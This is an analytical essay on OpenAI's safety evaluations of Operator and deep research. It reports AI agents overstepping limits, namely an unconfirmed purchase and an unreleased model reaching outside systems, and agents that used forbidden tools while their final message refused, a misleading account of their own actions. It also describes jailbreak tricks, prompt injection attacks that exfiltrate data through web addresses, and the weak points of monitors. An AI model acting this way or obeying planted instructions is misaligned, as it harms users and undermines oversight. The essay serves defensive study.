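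Another important difference is that OpenAI's interview questions measure tasks of about an hour, by its own estimate, whereas real machine-learning research takes a month to more than a year. Deep research did no better than o3-mini on the interview coding problems and about as well as other recent models on the multiple-choice questions. None of the tests measured a project lasting months, so the case against a High rating assumes, reasonably, that a model that struggles with a 24-hour competition would do worse on a much longer project.

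By 2026, SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful for measuring the best models, and OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). According to OpenAI, the best models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder reported that OpenAI abandoned the older test partly because several leading models could reproduce some of its original fixes from memory. Memory may have helped deep research too, but it cannot explain the model's gains on OpenAI's private code.

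### How persuasion left the framework

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in version 2 of the framework, published on 15 April 2025. It would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion.

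OpenAI now tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk counted as new if people could not have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not identify which ones it failed. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for showing where content came from.

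Experts interviewed in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that detects manipulated media, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that persuasion can be especially dangerous to children and to people under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies giving risks less priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

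An anonymous safety researcher defended OpenAI. He argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so usage rules are a reasonable way to deal with it. Persuasion can also be beneficial. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which chatbot conversations led people to question conspiracy theories.

Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, made a more fundamental objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The beta framework had defined Critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. He argued that harm from such a model might be impossible to remedy, because the people who could stop it could be persuaded not to. If so, persuasion would meet the criterion he thought OpenAI had used to exclude it.

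The argument is strong for a model that persuasive, though the 2025 scores gave little sign that one was close. The anonymous researcher's point about measurement is also fair, and OpenAI's doubts about its tests support it. But version 2 introduced research categories for risks that may be serious but that the company does not yet have good tests for. OpenAI could have made persuasion one of them and kept working on better tests within the framework.

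By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own safety framework in September 2025, drawing on its research into how AI systems manipulate people.

OpenAI brought persuasion back into its policies in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation, which covers uses such as election interference, as one of four categories of systemic risk, and it is the only one without defined tiers. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

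### How autonomy was divided

Version 2 also replaced model autonomy with three narrower categories. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

Separating them made sense because a model could greatly speed up AI research under close supervision without being able to survive on its own, and the two abilities need different tests. OpenAI kept self-improvement under full tracking because rapid, hard-to-follow progress could have severe, irreversible consequences. It believed it did not yet understand the other two risks well enough to treat them the same way.

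A model reaches the new High threshold for self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with their situation in 2024. This is closer to the real concern than a score on coding tasks, but no benchmark in the deep research assessment measured it. To measure it, OpenAI would have to study how much faster its researchers worked with the model.

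Thezvi agreed that the risks were distinct but objected to demoting autonomy and replication, since models were quickly improving at both. He also questioned the 2024 baseline, arguing that OpenAI would already have been close to the threshold if it had measured progress from 2021. And he noticed that OpenAI required only stronger security for models rated High in self-improvement, so it could still offer them to the public without the misuse safeguards it required in biology and cybersecurity.

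Autonomy remained part of OpenAI's safety decisions. If a model reaches High in any tracked category, version 2 of the framework calls for a report on safeguards against the model itself causing harm. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of the framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test.

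The ability that earned deep research its Medium rating has since become ordinary. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI lists reliably completing well-defined coding tasks as an example of the lowest of three tiers for loss of control. To reach the middle tier, a model must match an expert on complex, sustained work and reliably evade detection.

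## Harmful tasks, mistakes and personal data

The four risk levels concern only catastrophes. In separate tests, OpenAI checked both agents for smaller harms that users were much more likely to encounter. A user might ask for something illegal, or the agent might make an expensive mistake or compile a private individual's details from scattered web pages.

Both agents refused nearly all plainly harmful requests in OpenAI's tests. But Operator sometimes acted without the user's approval, and prompts written to get around deep research's safety training often succeeded.

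### What Operator refused to do

In its launch post on CUA, OpenAI described several layers of protection against misuse. It trained the model to refuse many harmful tasks and illegal or regulated activities. It blocked many gambling sites, adult sites, and drug and gun retailers. Automated checkers reviewed users' interactions in real time and could issue warnings or stop prohibited activity. Software and human reviewers later searched for abuses such as deception and threats to child safety.

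Users can't get around a blocklist by rewording a request, but the blocklist doesn't prevent harm on ordinary sites, such as a fraudulent listing on a marketplace. Either the model or the monitoring has to detect that kind of harm.

Operator also declined some perfectly legal tasks in which an error could be costly, including banking transactions and sensitive decisions.

When OpenAI moved Operator to o3 in May 2025, OpenAI published scores for the old and new versions.

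| Test | GPT-4o version | o3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing illicit activities | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Refusing prohibited financial activities | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Refusing to search for sensitive personal data | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Needless refusals (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Asking for confirmation when required | 92% | 94% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | 0.37 | 0.97 |

A model can get a high refusal rate by refusing anything that looks suspicious, and the GPT-4o version needlessly refused 30% of the time. The o3 version refused more of the harmful tasks and fewer of the acceptable ones, so it was better at telling them apart. The gain on harmful tasks may be tiny, though. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks, and in a set of 33, one failure would give a score of 0.97.

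Operator refused banking tasks less reliably than the launch post implied. In OpenAI's tests for the ChatGPT agent system card, the GPT-4o version of Operator refused 92% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, and the o3 version refused 98%. ChatGPT agent, the newest of the three, refused 89%.

### Two ways of scoring jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to trick a model into answering a request it would otherwise refuse. StrongREJECT, an academic test, combines known jailbreak techniques with forbidden requests. Taken at face value, the scores in the table mean that the GPT-4o version of Operator gave unsafe answers 63% of the time and the o3 version 3% of the time. But GPT-4o itself scored 0.89 in the deep research system card, which would suggest that turning it into Operator had undone much of its safety training.

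The 0.37 more likely comes from a stricter way of scoring the test. The simple method measures the share of all answers that are safe. The stricter one, goodness@0.1, counts only the answers to the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each request. Suppose a tester tries 30 techniques on one request and the model resists 27 of them. Its simple score is 0.90, but its goodness@0.1 is zero because only the three techniques that worked are counted.

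OpenAI has published both kinds of score for GPT-4o and o1. The o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025), published eight days after Operator's launch, lists a goodness@0.1 of 0.37 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) repeats that figure and lists 0.87 for o1.

| Model | Simple score | Goodness@0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| o1 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.87 |
| o3 | 0.97 | Not published |

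The GPT-4o version of Operator has the same score as plain GPT-4o under the stricter method, while o3 Operator has the same score as plain o3 under the simple one. This suggests that OpenAI scored the two versions of Operator by different methods, but it is an inference, because OpenAI labels both figures as simple scores and mentions no change of method. Otherwise, GPT-4o's simple score fell from 0.89 to 0.37 in Operator and matched the stricter score by chance. The GPT-4o version also scored 100% in every category of ordinary disallowed requests for which OpenAI gave a result, which would be odd for a model that had lost most of its safety training.

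If the inference is right, the two Operator scores are not comparable, and the jump from 0.37 to 0.97 greatly exaggerates the improvement. That would not make the older Operator safe, because people who want to break a model's rules will use the techniques that work best, and GPT-4o failed against those 63% of the time. OpenAI preferred the simple score for deep research partly because the stricter one is more sensitive to errors by the automatic grader, but the stricter score better reflects what a determined attacker could achieve.

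### Refusing in words and in actions

OpenAI ran the same conversation tests on o3 and o3 Operator, so their scores show more clearly what happens when a model becomes an agent. Both scored 0.97 on StrongREJECT, and they were within one percentage point of each other in every category of disallowed content except requests for what OpenAI calls semi-restricted personal data, where o3 scored 100% and o3 Operator 92%. o3 Operator had evidently kept most of the safety training, at least when answering questions.

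A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in chat may still comply when it acts as an agent. Kumar, Lau and colleagues studied this in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025). According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), their GPT-4o browser agent complied with 74% of harmful requests made directly, compared with 12% in chat. The result explains why OpenAI needed to train Operator, a different agent, specifically to refuse harmful browser tasks.

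Training a model to be a better agent can make it less likely to refuse harmful tasks, even if every training example is harmless. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary web navigation. The share of harmful web tasks it refused fell from 32% to 8%, and the share it completed rose from 24% to 62%. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of Operator's first base model, changed less after training on coding tasks. The share of harmful tasks it refused fell from 40% to 37%, and the share it completed rose from 30% to 42%.

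The drop in GPT-4o-mini's refusals is too small to explain the whole rise in completed tasks, much of which probably came from greater skill. Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful web tasks more often after training but completed four times as many. Developers therefore need to measure both refusals and completed harmful tasks, because an agent can become more dangerous even if its refusal rate doesn't fall.

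An agent's written refusal is also poor evidence that it took no action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools for work in fields such as finance and law. All six sometimes used a forbidden tool and then refused the request in their final message. In about a third of the 17,420 trials, the models were instructed to check that an action was authorized before using a tool, but the same behavior still occurred 219 times in those trials. OpenAI's addendum on o3 Operator does not explain whether its refusal scores are based on what the agent wrote, what it did or both.

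Agents can also recognize that a task is harmful and still carry it out. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents that operate phones to judge 144 tasks that broke regulations. GPT-5.4 classed 96.5% of them as harmful, but refused only 38% of the same tasks when told to perform them step by step. On real phones, it refused 76% of a sample of 50, often after it had already started. Two open-source agents refused none. Some tasks involved conduct that not every developer would want a model to refuse, such as flaunting wealth online, so the figures partly reflect the regulations Sun and colleagues chose.

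*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, a 2025 study of nine models, found that agents working through a graphical interface often got lost, so they completed fewer malicious tasks than agents with a terminal. Even GPT-5, which had the lowest success rate of the nine, completed almost half of the malicious tasks.

For Operator, the scores of 0.97 to 1.0 on harmful browser tasks are more relevant than the StrongREJECT result. They suggest that targeted training worked on the kinds of task OpenAI tested. The addendum includes no test that combined jailbreaks with harmful browser tasks, though a determined user would try that combination.

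### When Operator failed to ask

Even when a user means well, Operator can misunderstand the task. OpenAI's examples of possible mistakes range from a typo in an email to buying the wrong item or permanently deleting an important document. The main safeguard was that Operator paused to ask the user for approval. In OpenAI's test, the GPT-4o version asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

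At a 92% confirmation rate, the user would not have approved about eight of every 100 consequential actions. If these misses are independent, the chance of no misses in 100 actions is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰), and at least one miss is more likely than not by the ninth action. At the o3 version's 94% rate, the expected number of misses per 100 actions falls to six, and the ninth action becomes the twelfth. Most of the unapproved actions would probably be what the user wanted anyway.

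The average doesn't show which actions the agent takes without confirmation. Suppose the 100 actions are 80 calendar entries, 12 emails and 8 payments. An agent that skips confirmation for eight calendar entries scores 92%, and so does one that skips it for every payment. The first agent's mistakes take a few minutes to undo, while the second may spend the user's money eight times without permission.

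Soon after Operator's launch, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had logged it in to grocery services that stored his credit cards. He walked away, and a few minutes later his card company alerted him to a purchase on Instacart, he wrote in a column that the NZ Herald reprinted. Operator had bought eggs priced at $13.19, and tips and fees brought the total to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and promised stricter requirements for transactions.

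A confirmation would have helped only if it had been accurate. Operator told Fowler that the order came to $19.68. In another test, it missed a minus sign and reported a $13 saving on an internet plan as a price of $13 a month. A user who approves the agent's summary without checking the page may also approve its mistakes.

OpenAI's later results show why separate scores for different types of action are useful. By May, the o3 version asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test set, so all its misses involved other actions. In July, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation 91.0% of the time overall, but it asked before every financial transaction and every change to editing permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. This is a better record than a 95% average with misses among the payments. Without the number of transactions, however, it is unclear how much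 confidence to place in a perfect score.

The two-point improvement from the GPT-4o Operator to the o3 version is too small to mean much. In the July retest, they scored 90.8% and 92.1%, so changing the test moved the scores about as much as changing the model did. OpenAI also thought the July test understated ChatGPT agent's confirmation rate, because the grader had marked many successes as failures.

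These scores count only missed confirmations, so an agent could reach 100% by asking before every click. That would soon tire users, who may start approving requests without reading them. Fowler already considered Operator's constant pauses for information one of its biggest limitations.

OpenAI added Watch Mode, which requires the user to supervise Operator on especially sensitive sites such as email. As OpenAI described it for ChatGPT agent, the agent pauses when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. Watch Mode lets the user catch errors for which the model would not ask for confirmation, but only if the user notices them in time. It evidently did not cover Fowler's grocery order, since Operator carried on after he left. Confirmations and Watch Mode are also defences against instructions planted in web pages.

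### Other people's data and the user's own

Operator could expose its user's private information by typing it into the wrong form. OpenAI relied mainly on confirmations to prevent this. It manually reviewed nine scenarios with the o3 version and found that the remaining risk was low, but nine scenarios are too few to estimate how often such leaks would happen.

Deep research posed more of a risk to people who had never used it. A person's address, interests and past activities may each be public but hard to find. A product that collects them into one cited report makes stalking much easier. The model was good at this kind of search. On PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people, it answered 86% of questions correctly, compared with 55% for o1.

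OpenAI had long trained its models to refuse requests for private information such as a home address, even when the information was online. For deep research, it revised its rules on personal data, created new training examples, added a blocklist and monitored for abuse. It then measured how often the model followed the rules, with and without safeguards.

| Test set | Without safeguards | Released version |
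|---|---|---|
| 55 examples written by hand | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 200 examples generated by a model or program | 0.78 | 0.98 |

The safeguards reduced failures from about 17 to 2 in the first set and from 44 to 4 in the second. The handwritten examples were harder for both versions, so the 0.98 may somewhat overstate the model's performance. A larger uncertainty is whether the model would recognize a harmful request split into pieces. Someone could ask about a person's employer one day and their running club the next, then combine the answers. The published scores do not show how the model handled that approach.

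### Risky advice and running code

Deep research could also assemble dangerous advice from harmless-looking sources. One outside tester used it to identify the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. Testers got past some refusals with role-play, euphemisms, deliberate misspellings and Morse code.

OpenAI had testers rank different models' answers by safety in conversations seeking risky advice, such as help with planning an attack. All the models could browse. The testers judged deep research safer than GPT-4o in 59% of comparisons, but safer than o3-mini in 45%. OpenAI then turned the conversations into an automated test, on which deep research gave safe answers 67% of the time, o3-mini 61% and GPT-4o 40%.

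The two methods therefore gave different results on whether deep research was safer than o3-mini. The human testers may have penalized deep research for giving more detail, which would make an unsafe answer more useful, while the automated test measured only whether an answer was unsafe. Deep research still gave unsafe answers to a third of these prompts, but the testers had written them to provoke failures, so this is not its failure rate in normal use. On OpenAI's standard test of disallowed requests, 97% of deep research's answers were safe.

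Deep research ran Python code in the same offline sandbox as GPT-4o, so a harmful or badly written program could not contact an outside server. Because OpenAI relied on this isolation instead of the model's judgement, the protection holds even if a jailbreak succeeds, provided the sandbox is secure. OpenAI relaxed the restriction in ChatGPT agent, whose terminal could download images and certain datasets from the internet.

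## Prompt injection in the two products

An agent can also cause harm when its user's request is harmless. In a prompt injection attack, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them instead of the user's. For example, if a user asks for the best toaster, the model might recommend the one that a web page's owner told it to.

OpenAI tested both products for vulnerability to prompt injection. Only 2 of 1,166 attacks succeeded against the released deep research model, but nearly all the attacks had also failed against a version without the launch safety training. In a separate test, attacks on the model behind Operator succeeded about a fifth of the time, though that figure doesn't account for the product's other defences. Neither result could affect a risk rating, because the Preparedness Framework doesn't track prompt injection as a category.

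### What a misled agent can do

OpenAI identified that an attacker could make deep research give a wrong answer or reveal something the user wanted to keep private. In OpenAI's example of the second harm, a programmer asks about some code and leaves in it an API key (a secret string of characters that gives access to an online service). A planted instruction might lead the model to send the key out in a web request.

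Operator has both problems, and it can also act in any account where the user has logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes much the same dangers for a later agent that works inside OpenAI's own web browser. They include forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files.

Deep research probably encounters more untrusted text, since it may read many pages for one report. Operator usually reads fewer pages, but a single malicious page can do more damage. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses attacks in similar terms, saying that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The February 2025 version of deep research had many sources but few sinks, whereas a logged-in Operator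 had many sinks.

### The ten tests of deep research

OpenAI created new training data to help deep research resist planted instructions. It then tried five attacks on the research version, which lacked the launch safety training, and on the released version. It ran each attack with text only and with material that included images, making ten tests. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, with the number of attempts in brackets.

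| Aim of the attack | Text, research version | Text, released version | Images, research version | Images, released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model answer with a phrase such as "hacked" | 4.04% (198) | 0% (197) | 9.38% (32) | 0% (39) |
| Make it answer with a phrase such as "access granted" | 3.13% (192) | 0% (196) | 10.71% (28) | 0% (32) |
| Put a random location in the answer | 3.50% (200) | 0.51% (197) | 18.52% (27) | 2.63% (38) |
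| Recommend or advertise a website | 3.05% (197) | 0% (197) | 5.41% (37) | 0% (35) |
| Do an irrelevant translation | 1.51% (199) | 0% (198) | 13.51% (37) | 0% (37) |

The percentages correspond to 48 successes in 1,147 attempts against the research version and two in 1,166 against the released one. The training clearly helped with these attacks. The two that still succeeded both put a random location in the answer. They may have worked because a place name looks more like a genuine answer than the word "hacked" does, but with only two successes, the pattern could easily be chance.

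The zeros for images are weaker evidence than they look because the samples were small. If an attack had a true success rate of 7.4%, all 39 attempts would still fail about one time in twenty (0.926³⁹), so zero successes in 39 attempts can't rule out a rate of about 7%. Some of the text tests had zero successes in 197 attempts, which lowers that limit to about 1.5%. The five image tests combined had one success in 181 attempts, which suggests a rate below about 2.6%, provided the five attacks are similar enough to treat as one.

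A larger problem is that the attacks were weak. Even without the launch safety training, the model resisted about 97% of the text attacks, so the test could barely distinguish a fairly robust model from a very robust one. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those it tested and acknowledged that a risk remained.

All ten tests also measured whether the attacker could change the model's answer or give it an extra task, but none measured whether the model would leak data, the more serious of the two harms OpenAI had identified. To guard against leaks, OpenAI relied partly on a restriction outside the model.

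Attacks on the research version succeeded 11% of the time when the material included images, compared with 3% for text alone. The higher rate for images is also a concern for Operator, because it reads everything from screenshots.

### Why deep research could not make up web addresses

A web address can carry data as well as identify a page. When someone searches an online shop for "red shoes", the words often appear in the address of the results page. An attacker who controls a website can therefore collect information from a model by getting it to open an address on that site that contains the information. The site's server records the request, which the attacker can then read.

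OpenAI did not let deep research construct arbitrary web addresses or navigate to them. A misled model might still try to send the programmer's API key to the attacker, but it could not put the key into an address and open that address. The ban on constructing addresses also matters for links in the finished report, because a user who clicked a link containing the key could send it to the attacker without realizing it.

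This is better protection than training alone because it can work even after an attack has fooled the model. But it does not prevent wrong answers, since an attacker does not need a web request to make deep research recommend a particular toaster.

OpenAI has since replaced or supplemented the ban with a more flexible check called Safe Url, which it was applying to deep research's searches and page visits by March 2026. Safe Url checks whether the agent would send something it learned in the conversation to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

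The change was timely because ChatGPT could by then read private material such as email. Outside security researchers reported a 2025 attack in which a malicious email was disguised as a routine message about staff changes. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails. The attack and the product had both changed since the February tests, so the 50% rate can't be compared directly with the earlier near-zero rates. It still supports OpenAI's warning that real attacks would be harder to resist than those in its own tests.

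### Operator's layers of defence

At Operator's launch, OpenAI classed prompt injection as a particularly important type of model mistake. It trained CUA to identify and ignore planted instructions. In an early session in which OpenAI attacked its own system, the model recognized every case but one. The launch post does not give the number of cases, so the detection rate cannot be calculated from it.

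In addition to the model itself, OpenAI used a separate model, the monitor, which examines what is on the screen and pauses Operator if it detects anything suspicious. Software and human reviewers also looked for suspicious patterns of access, which OpenAI could add to the monitor within hours. These updates can protect later users from a new attack, but not the users it reaches first.

Operator's confirmations and Watch Mode, which guard against ordinary mistakes, also give the user a chance to stop an agent that has started following an attacker's instructions. Operator also refuses to carry out banking transactions, which limits what an attacker could gain. But confirmations depend on the model asking for them, and an attacker has an incentive to stop it from asking, so the 92% confirmation rate may not hold under attack.

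When OpenAI moved Operator to o3 in May 2025, it repeated its earlier injection test and reported a "base level of susceptibility" of 20%, down from 23% for the GPT-4o version. The improvement may be due to chance, since if the test contained 100 attacks, for example, the new version would have fallen for only three fewer.

The 20% figure covers only the model, without the monitor, which OpenAI called the primary layer of defence and had not changed, or any intervention by the user. If the monitor missed one in ten of the attacks that fool the model, 2% of attacks would get past both. But the monitor's miss rate on those attacks may be higher than its overall rate, because an instruction subtle enough to fool one model may be more likely than average to fool another.

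The addendum also does not describe the test set behind the figure or how much harm a successful attack would have done. Getting an agent to open an irrelevant page is much less serious than getting it to forward an email. A rate for single attacks also does not show how likely at least one is to succeed when an agent encounters several. If the model were the only protection and had a 20% chance of failing each time, the chance that at least one of three independent attacks would succeed is 49%.

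OpenAI later expressed doubts about filters similar to Operator's primary defence. In March 2026, it wrote that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, the manipulation of people through false but plausible stories. It said that filters meant to separate malicious inputs from ordinary ones usually miss these attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Operator's monitor has a similar task, and a screenshot of a plausible business email may show nothing suspicious.

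Operator's defences did not stop every attack in practice. In February 2025, outside researchers used prompt injection to make it leak private data.

### Data theft in the July 2025 tests

OpenAI made the most informative comparison when it assessed ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator and deep research. It tested all three models on attacks in a visual browser. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted without monitors or other safeguards.

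| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Not fetching private data and then leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was the best at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but it did worse than the older o3 version of Operator on both tests of data theft. The gap was small for data already in the conversation. When the agent had to fetch the data, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against ChatGPT agent and 25% against o3 Operator.

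All three models were worst at resisting the attack that required the most work from them. For it to succeed, the agent had to find the sensitive information, perhaps in another account, and then send it. Each step may look normal to the agent because users routinely ask it to find information and pass it on, so the extra steps may not help it notice the attack.

A single susceptibility figure is inadequate. A developer who reported only the first row of these results could claim steady progress from one product to the next, even though the newest agent was more likely than its predecessor to give away a user's data.

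ChatGPT agent's results also help put the deep research tests in context. The agent resisted 99.5% of a set of computer-generated attacks on its text browser, but only 95% of visual attacks based on scenarios that human testers had found. The two sets targeted different browsers, so the source of the attacks may not explain the whole gap. Still, near-perfect scores on easy or artificial attacks are a poor guide to how well a system resists determined human attackers.

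OpenAI recognized that prompt injection could do more damage in ChatGPT agent because the agent could use more tools at once. OpenAI therefore turned off ChatGPT's memory, through which an attack could have exposed facts from earlier conversations, and restricted what the terminal could request from the web.

### "A frontier, unsolved security problem"

When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". He expected attackers to spend significant time and resources on defeating the agent. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, welcomed the admission but doubted that guardrails could solve the problem. He argued that 99% is a failing grade in security because a motivated attacker will look for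 the remaining 1%.

That argument is strongest when an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success, and weaker when each failure exposes the attacker or a success does little damage. Willison therefore gave more praise to a setting that lets the agent browse without access to the user's accounts, because it reduces the damage from a successful attack, not just the chance of one.

He also tried to trigger Watch Mode in Atlas on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on an online banking site. The agent kept working on both sites after he switched to another application. This was an informal check of a later product, but Watch Mode can only require supervision on sensitive sites if it detects them.

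In December, OpenAI went further than Stuckey and wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams on the web. It had used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker, which could try out attacks in a simulator. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox misled the agent into sending the user's resignation to the chief executive.

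The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected to the comparison with scams. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as trust and time pressure, whereas injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, which cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from an attacker's. The distinction matters because engineers can redesign software but not people. However, the comparison fits the social engineering attacks OpenAI described in 2026, in which the planted text misleads the model about the situation instead of just giving it a command.

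### Where things stood in 2026

Automated attackers showed that earlier tests had been too easy. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a model that OpenAI had trained to attack other models. In tests against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13% of the same set. GPT-Red also got a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to slash prices and cancel another customer's order. The July 2025 scores for Operator drew on scenarios from human testers, so a strong automated attacker would probably have done considerably better against Operator.

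OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its newer models. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of direct attacks, which come from the user. Attacks through outside content, the kind that threatened Operator and deep research, succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another large improvement in September. In OpenAI's internal test, the share of outside-content attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. A test by the security firm Gray Swan showed a smaller gain. When attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, their estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, about a threefold reduction. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI trained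 Astra against GPT-Red, which also generated the internal test's attacks.

OpenAI also tested dots, agents built on Astra that run continuously and read new emails as they arrive. An automated attacker made 2,638 valid attempts, refining its emails after each failure, and never succeeded. The attempts came from only 100 chains of related attempts, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent attempts. If they had been independent, the result would put the true success rate below about 0.11%, which would be far stronger than zero in 39. Human testers found some vulnerabilities, which typically required a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques. OpenAI decided that it could launch the product while continuing to fix them.

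Anthropic's results show that prompt injection can succeed far more often against a model alone than against the same model with safeguards. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the newer Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when one safeguard scanned incoming material and another blocked dangerous actions. Without those safeguards, the rate was 3.7%.

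The risk to Operator's users may therefore have been much lower than 20%, though Anthropic's safeguards are not evidence of how well OpenAI's 2025 monitor worked.

Prompt injection remains a threat despite progress on tests. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organization that promotes software security, still considered it an "unresolved problem" in how generative AI works. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way. Even at Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, an attack that reached 10,000 agents would succeed about 21 times.

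### Why injection could not raise a rating

Under the beta framework, OpenAI rated models in four categories, none of which covered a model's vulnerability to planted instructions. The cybersecurity category covered only attacks made with a model. OpenAI reported deep research's injection tests among its other safety challenges, apart from the ratings, and dealt with Operator's under model mistakes, so the test results could not have changed either product's ratings.

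This separation is defensible because the framework concerns catastrophes, and in early 2025 a misled agent was far more likely to leak one person's emails than to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Operator was also available only to Pro subscribers in one country. If the framework gave its highest ratings to serious but limited harms, it would be less useful for identifying models that could contribute to a catastrophe.

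Resistance to injection is also distinct from dangerous capability, and both can increase together. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity while finding it significantly more robust to injection than its predecessor. If a single rating covered both, better resistance could hide greater hacking ability. Injection risk also depends heavily on the product, since the same model is safer if it cannot construct web addresses or log in to an email account.

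The case against separation starts with the beta framework, whose ratings after mitigation took account of safeguards. OpenAI also cited deep research's speed and usage limits when it explained the persuasion rating. If product features can help lower a rating, it is hard to see why a serious weakness in the product should never help raise one. OpenAI also described its list of categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for others.

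Injection can also undermine safeguards against misuse. Many of them, such as banning accounts or giving only trusted customers access to hacking abilities, are designed for cases where the dangerous person is the user. An attacker who hijacks a trusted customer's agent doesn't need an account. The attacker could gain much more from hijacking a model that can break into well-defended systems than from hijacking Operator, which was a clumsy assistant.

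The possible scale of an attack has also grown. Many copies of an agent share the same weaknesses, so one successful attack may work on all of them. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw attacks spread between simulated agents, which copied the planted instructions into their own emails and files. OpenAI compared this to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It saw no effects outside the simulation and planned to train future models not to pass on such instructions.

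Severity is the main obstacle to making prompt injection a tracked risk under version 2 of the framework. OpenAI requires a plausible route to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no result from Operator or deep research came close to showing one. Prompt injection does meet the requirement that a risk be measurable, and is probably easier to measure than persuasion ever was. It also counts as new if hijacking an agent allows harm on a scale or at a cost that was impossible with the tools of 2021.

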